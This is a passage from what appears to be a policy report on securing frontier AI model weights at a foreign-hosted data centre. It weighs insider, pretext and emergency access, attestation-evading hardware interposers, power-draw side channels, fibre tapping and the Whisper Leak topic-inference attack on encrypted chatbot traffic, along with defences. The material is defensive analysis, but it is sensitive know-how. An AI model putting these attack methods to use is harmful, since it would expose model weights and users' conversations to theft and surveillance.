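Ownership can also affect whether the operator can trust a machine's certificate. Sakurai describes an Intel scheme in which a machine's owner signs a certificate stating that the machine is theirs. If G42 owned the machines, the operator would be relying on a certificate from the party it needs protection from. The operator should instead sign its own list of processors, whoever paid for them, and the contract should allow this.

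### Getting through the inner door

The best reply to this criticism is that the operator still controls the inner perimeter. If only its own employees can reach the racks, the operator is the physical host in the sense that matters to the chipmakers. Someone acting for the local host would then need an insider, a pretext or an emergency to get in.

An insider is probably the most useful of these, because an employee may have both access to the rack and some control over its software, and TEE.fail requires both. The operator can assign physical access and software control to different people and require two employees to be present whenever someone opens a server, though two people can still conspire.

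A pretext, such as a leaking coolant pipe, gives the landlord's technician a reason to enter the hall but does not provide a login. An escort can watch one technician fairly easily, but watching twenty during a major repair would be much harder. Moving cooling equipment outside the hall would make many of these visits unnecessary.

An emergency gives an intruder more freedom because the operator's staff leave. After the first strike on Amazon's UAE data centres, the fire department cut the power and the company had to wait for permission to restore it. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with Amazon's servers. But a server opened during such an outage wouldn't stand out for being offline, because every other machine would have lost power too. A passive interposer wouldn't change the software's measurement, so attestation would look normal after the restart.

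The operator therefore shouldn't let machines fetch their keys automatically after an evacuation. It could first compare the racks with its inventory, check the seals and cancel the certificates of any missing servers. Sakurai mentions using a factory reset to clear certain attestation data on Intel machines before an organisation puts them into service. Repeating the reset on suspect machines might make a stolen key useless. Even a quick check would take a long time at a site with 7,000 racks, so the operator would want to bring back one hall at a time.

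### Sensors, erasure and keys held abroad

Operators can put chips that don't resist physical attack in cabinets that detect one. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) cites Apple's private AI cloud as an example of certified hardware combined with intrusion detection. Intrusion detection for an AI rack could include door switches, light sensors and a fine wire mesh that breaks if someone drills through the panel. The sensors need their own batteries because an intruder may wait for a power cut.

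When a sensor detects an intrusion, the rack can erase its keys and overwrite the weights in GPU memory. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory and can write roughly 8 terabytes a second, so overwriting that memory should take a few hundredths of a second. This works only if the sensor detects the intruder before the intruder disables it.

False alarms need not be expensive if each rack erases only its own keys. If each of 7,000 racks had one false alarm every ten years, the site would have 700 a year, or about two a day. At the earlier estimate of $16.4 million a day for the whole site, an idle rack wastes about $2,300 a day, so two four-hour interruptions would cost less than $800. An alarm that shut down the entire site for an hour would waste nearly $700,000. Losing one rack can also interrupt a training run on thousands of others, so operators might keep spare racks ready to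 take over.

Keeping the keys outside the host country gives the operator another chance to stop a theft. The key server can refuse to release a key to a machine whose sensors have triggered, or whose identity another machine is already using. It can also require human approval after an unexplained outage. But it cannot take back weights that an intruder has copied, or detect an attack that triggers no sensor. The operator should use a different key for each machine or group of machines, so that deceiving the server once doesn't expose every copy of the weights.

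Withholding keys protects the weights but stops the service. A host that wanted to disrupt the site could therefore send inspectors to the inner door and let the operator shut itself down. The host wouldn't have to cut any power, and it could insist it only wanted a safety check. On the earlier estimate, a gigawatt site would lose about $65 million in sales for each day the operator withheld the keys.

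The operator therefore needs to decide in advance which intrusions justify a shutdown. A visitor in the corridor might justify moving the newest model off the nearest racks, while opening a cabinet should immediately erase its keys. If armed police enter the hall, the operator should probably erase everything, because it can restore a service later but can't recover a stolen model. Asad and colleagues note that no chip can guarantee availability against "an adversary who controls the power switch", so customers who can't tolerate a stoppage need a second site anyway.

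### Keeping the best weights at home, or sealing them in

Keeping the newest model in the United States and running only older ones abroad is the one remedy that doesn't depend on guards, sensors or chips working as intended, because nobody can copy weights from a hall that has never held them. But the operator would need enough computing power at home, and customers whose data must stay in the host country couldn't use the newest model.

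A more ambitious idea is the secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues describe as tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse. They drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, though RAND, a research organisation, put the paper through independent review. These experts want someone to build the module, but their ranking doesn't show that a finished one exists.

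For a large model, such a module would probably have to enclose the GPUs as well as the storage. Otherwise the weights would have to leave it whenever the model ran. It could accept users' questions and send out answers through one narrow connection. If the connection allowed one megabyte a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take

1,000,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000,000 seconds

or about 11.6 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. The operator would have time to notice, provided that it monitored the traffic and the limit was in hardware that the thief couldn't change.

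Frequent repairs would be a problem, because technicians would have to erase a sealed module before opening it to replace a part. Larger modules would lose more working chips with each repair, while smaller ones would need more connections between them, each of which would need protection. The operator would also have to trust the factory and the delivery route to the hall.

The new hardware may also arrive too late for the first halls. Gekker and colleagues expect SL-5, the highest level in a set of security standards for AI companies, to take at least five years to achieve. An operator that replaces its servers every four years could be on its second generation of chips by then. In the meantime, the operator can keep its own list of approved processors, require human approval before restarting after an evacuation, and leave its most valuable model out of any hall where it can't control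 who opens the racks.

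## Measurements from outside: what power draw and fibre traffic reveal

A host that never enters the data hall still supplies the site's electricity and moves its data through the carriers it licenses. It can measure both power draw and traffic without touching a server, and the operator would struggle to notice. These measurements can show when the machines are busy and roughly what kind of work they are doing, but they are a poor way to steal a model.

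### The rhythm of a training run

At every step of a training run, the chips compute at close to full power, then exchange their results while much of their circuitry sits idle. The cycle takes about a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability, gives computing's share of the cycle as 55% to 80%.

Because the chips wait for one another, their pauses coincide. When 100,000 chips fluctuate in step, their combined power swing is 100,000 times that of one chip; if they fluctuated independently, it would be about 316 times, the square root of their number. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Ko and Zhu assume a smaller drop of about 30%.

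Serving users' requests doesn't produce synchronised swings in power draw, because the requests start and finish at different times. The load instead follows users' daily and weekly habits, according to Mughees and colleagues, while training runs steadily for days or months. A host might therefore get some idea of which kind of work dominates, even from half-hourly meter readings.

### Detecting the rhythm from the site's total load

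*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter on a whole facility could detect the training cycle. The simulated data centre ran one large job, either training or inference, that made up 90% of the computing load, and eight small jobs that shared the rest. Each simulated recording lasted five minutes.

The cycle is hard to follow because its length drifts, for example when one overheated chip slows all the others. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the training runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research instead. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and scores each frequency by how strongly it stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with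 the highest total score, subtracting a penalty whenever the path jumps to another frequency.

This method detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, whereas an unconcealed run would set off about 276 alarms or more. An operator can disguise the rhythm and sometimes escape detection, but the most effective disguises make training considerably more expensive.

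The study concerns inspectors verifying international agreements on AI, not spying, and it used no measurements from a real multi-GPU facility. Its weakest part is the simulated inference load, which the researchers designed themselves and have not checked against real recordings. It seems reasonable to infer that a host could use the same method, since it may already own the place where the meter would go. But an alarm would only show that the load had a steady rhythm, and some large batches of inference can produce a similar one.

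For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

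The 97% and 96% figures measure different things, since one comes from a real chip at close range and the other from a simulated building. The close-range result is also less useful to a host, because anyone who can clamp a probe inside a server has already passed the inner door and could try to attack the server's memory instead.

### Whether the host's meters are fast enough

In the simulation, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With averages over a full second, it fell to 32%, however often the meter reported them. Averaging over τ seconds shrinks a swing that repeats f times a second by the factor

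|sin(π × f × τ)| ÷ (π × f × τ)

For a one-second cycle, this is 0.64 with half-second averages and zero with one-second averages, because every one-second average covers exactly one cycle and so has the same value.

Ordinary utility equipment varies a lot in speed, as the table shows. The intervals are typical values.

| Instrument | Interval between readings | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | 15 to 30 minutes | Daily pattern of use |
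| Substation telemetry | About one second or longer | Starts, stops and slow swings |
| Synchrophasor | Hundredths of a second | The training rhythm |
| Probe beside a GPU | Ten-millionths of a second | The kind of work on one chip |

Mughees and colleagues describe a 2025 investigation in which Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second to one data-centre campus. Records from synchrophasors, which take precisely timed measurements of voltage and current on the grid, showed that the oscillation had lasted for months. Recording it properly takes at least 29.4 readings a second, far more than the simulated meter needed. This is good evidence that a utility can detect a fast oscillation and trace it to a single site, but it does not show that training caused the oscillation.

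Slower substation telemetry can still reveal whether several sites are working together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, developed a method for this using one-second readings and tested it on a simulated grid with three AI sites. In the simplest case, where N sites vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their index is

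(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The measure is about 0.33 for three unrelated sites and rises to 0.93 when the correlation between them is 0.9. If the UAE spread its AI campus over several locations and the operator trained one model across them, the power company might notice. The method works best on episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, much longer than the pauses in the Kimpson simulation. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe a spike in power during the communication phase, whereas most of the other work describes a dip.

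The host could also ask the operator what it is running. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a non-binding alert from the body that oversees North American grid reliability, tells grid planners to collect information on what a large computing site is for, such as AI training or inference, with percentages for a site that does both. The alert also recommends fault recorders at these sites, which record continuously at low resolution and switch to a higher resolution when a disturbance triggers them. A host's utility could make the same requests, and the operator would find them hard to refuse because grid engineers have good reasons to want this information.

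Existing meters are therefore a minor obstacle to a determined host. If a meter is too slow, the utility or a landlord that owns the switchgear can install a faster one. Some training may require a faster meter than the simulation suggests, because Mughees and colleagues describe communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds, which would repeat 20 to 40 times a second.

### What batteries and load smoothing hide

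Operators already want to remove these swings, which can damage electrical equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that did this at a working cluster by running dummy calculations on the GPUs whenever the real work left them idle. The training pulses disappeared from the cluster's power draw, and performance fell by less than 3%.

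For a gigawatt site, a 3% loss would waste about $490,000 of capital value a day, based on the earlier estimate. The dummy work also uses electricity. If power would otherwise drop by 30% for a third of each cycle, filling the gap takes an average of 100 megawatts, or 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. At the Saudi tariff used earlier, that would cost about $115,000 a day.

Batteries can smooth the load without wasting chip time. On the same assumptions, each pause leaves a gap of

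300 megawatts × ⅓ second = 100 megajoules ≈ 28 kilowatt-hours

which is less than a typical electric car's battery holds. But the equipment would have to handle hundreds of megawatts and go through about 86,400 cycles a day. *EasyRider* puts the batteries in the racks, so that the grid supplies a gradually changing load.

Where the battery sits matters if the landlord is taking the measurements. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a battery that flattens the load has to charge and discharge in time with the training, so a meter on the battery, or between the battery and the chips, would recover the rhythm. At a site where the landlord runs the electrical plant, a large battery beside the switchgear would therefore hide little from the landlord. Batteries inside the racks, or software that smooths the load, would work better. Even then, the total load would show when a large job started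 and stopped, unless the operator kept the machines busy between jobs.

A host could use this information to time other actions. For example, when a long training run suddenly ends, the hall may now hold a finished model, and that would be a good time for an insider to try to copy it.

### Why power readings do not reveal the weights

A reading at the substation adds up the consumption of perhaps 100,000 chips and their cooling. Suppose, very generously, that each reading contained 16 bits of information about the weights and the meter took two a second. Collecting the 8 trillion bits of a one-terabyte model would take

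8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 32 = 250,000,000,000 seconds

or about 7,900 years.

Measurements right next to a chip can reveal more. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues held an electromagnetic probe close to the chip of a small Nvidia computer and recovered weights from a simple neural network. They also detected signs of individual weights in a small language model running on a gaming GPU, from a metre away and through glass. That test took 2 million recordings and assumed that the attacker already knew the neighbouring weights. They conclude that exploiting the leak at a distance is "not yet practical" and that extracting a full model remains difficult even at close range. Metal shielding would stop the distant leak. A listener outside a hall would be much farther away and would face signals from thousands of chips at once.

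### What a carrier can learn from encrypted fibre

A fibre connection carries data and metadata, such as addresses and volumes, and the timing of the traffic can also be informative. Anyone tapping the line can read unencrypted data. A technician can divert a little light by bending the fibre or inserting a splitter, though the operator may notice the small loss of signal. A carrier can copy the traffic inside its own equipment, where the operator cannot check.

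In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had tapped links between data centres belonging to Google and Yahoo, citing documents leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. The tap was outside the United States, and an unnamed telecommunications provider had given the agencies access. The companies had not fully encrypted these private links, and both announced more encryption afterwards. A host with influence over its carriers would have the same opportunity to tap the links of a US-run data hall.

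The standard remedy is link encryption, in which a device at each end of the fibre encrypts all the traffic, including the addresses. The carrier can then see little more than the line's two ends and how busy it is. TLS, which protects ordinary web connections, hides less because it leaves the addresses exposed and adds only a small constant to the size of each message.

### Guessing the topic of a conversation

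The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal what people are discussing with a chatbot. A chatbot usually sends its answer a word or part of a word at a time, so the messages vary in size and timing with the text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested whether an eavesdropper could use this pattern to recognise a topic. The researchers put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, to 28 language models and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic.

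The best classifier for each model scored between 71% and 100% on a measure where 100% means perfect separation, and for 13 models it scored 98% or higher. The researchers estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic, the classifiers for 17 models could find a fifth of those conversations without flagging any others by mistake.

This estimate probably overstates how well a spy would do. Among a million conversations, 100 would be about the topic and the classifier would find 20 of them. But even if the classifier raised no false alarms in a test on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000, which would mean flagging about 250 unrelated conversations as well. McDonald and Bar Or recommend caution about the projection, though they also found that more training data made the attack stronger.

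They tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect:

- Adding random padding to each message reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending five pieces of text at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and worked much better on most other models.
- Injecting fake messages reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the current attack impractical, although none of the fixes removes the leak completely.

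A host can try this kind of traffic analysis on its own residents without having a data hall on its territory, because its carriers handle their traffic even when the model runs in Virginia. A local hall adds to the risk mainly for foreign users whose requests go to it. The operator could make it harder for an observer at the meet-me room to separate individual conversations by bundling many of them into one encrypted link.

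### A model transfer as a burst of traffic

Suppose that the weights of a new model take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that the operator sends them to the hall over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. The transfer takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds

at full speed. On a fairly quiet line, the carrier might notice that 2 terabytes arrived in under three minutes, even though it couldn't read any of them.

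A burst of fibre traffic on its own is weak evidence of a new model, because backups and training data can be just as large. Its direction helps, since a new model is inbound traffic while a training checkpoint being backed up abroad is outbound. If the host also measured a change in power draw soon after the burst, it might infer that the operator had installed a new model, though not which one or how good it was.

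### Recording now and decrypting later

A host can store encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking it years later. Recording everything on a fully used 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 1.08 petabytes of storage a day, but a host that kept only suspicious bursts could fit a 2-terabyte transfer on a single drive.

Most secure connections use a public-key method to agree on a temporary key, then encrypt the data with a faster cipher, usually AES. A future quantum computer could break many of these public-key methods, so the US standards agency NIST has published post-quantum replacements. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would complete their move to post-quantum cryptography in the first half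 of 2027. AES looks safer for now. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, but the attack affects no system in service.

Upgrading a link protects future transfers but not traffic that someone has already recorded. An operator can add protection by encrypting the weights separately before sending them and delivering the key by another route. A model that leads the field today may have little commercial value in five years, but customers' medical or government records could stay sensitive for much longer.

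### Hiding the transfer

The operator can hide a burst by keeping the link equally full at all times, filling any gaps with meaningless encrypted data. If it leases a whole channel on the fibre, this costs little beyond the equipment, because the price doesn't depend on traffic. A full 100-gigabit link carries 1.08 million gigabytes a day, so an operator that pays by volume would spend $10,800 a day at an assumed one cent per gigabyte, which is trivial for a gigawatt site. Constant-rate sending is much less practical for connections to individual users, since every phone would have to receive a steady stream of filler.

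Spreading the transfer of 2 terabytes of weights over a day needs only about 185 megabits a second, less than 0.2% of the link's capacity, and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic. The only drawback is that the operator has to wait a day to use the model.

A courier could carry the same 2 terabytes on a portable drive for the price of a flight. A 20-hour journey would average about 222 megabits a second, slightly faster than the slow transfer. The network carrier would have no burst to observe and no ciphertext to record, but the drive would have to pass through the host's customs, where an officer could hold it, copy it or tamper with it. If the drive were encrypted, a copy would be as unreadable as intercepted traffic, provided the courier didn't carry the key. A courier makes sense for a few major models a year if the operator trusts its control of freight more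 than its control of the fibre, but users' requests and daily updates would still have to go over the network.
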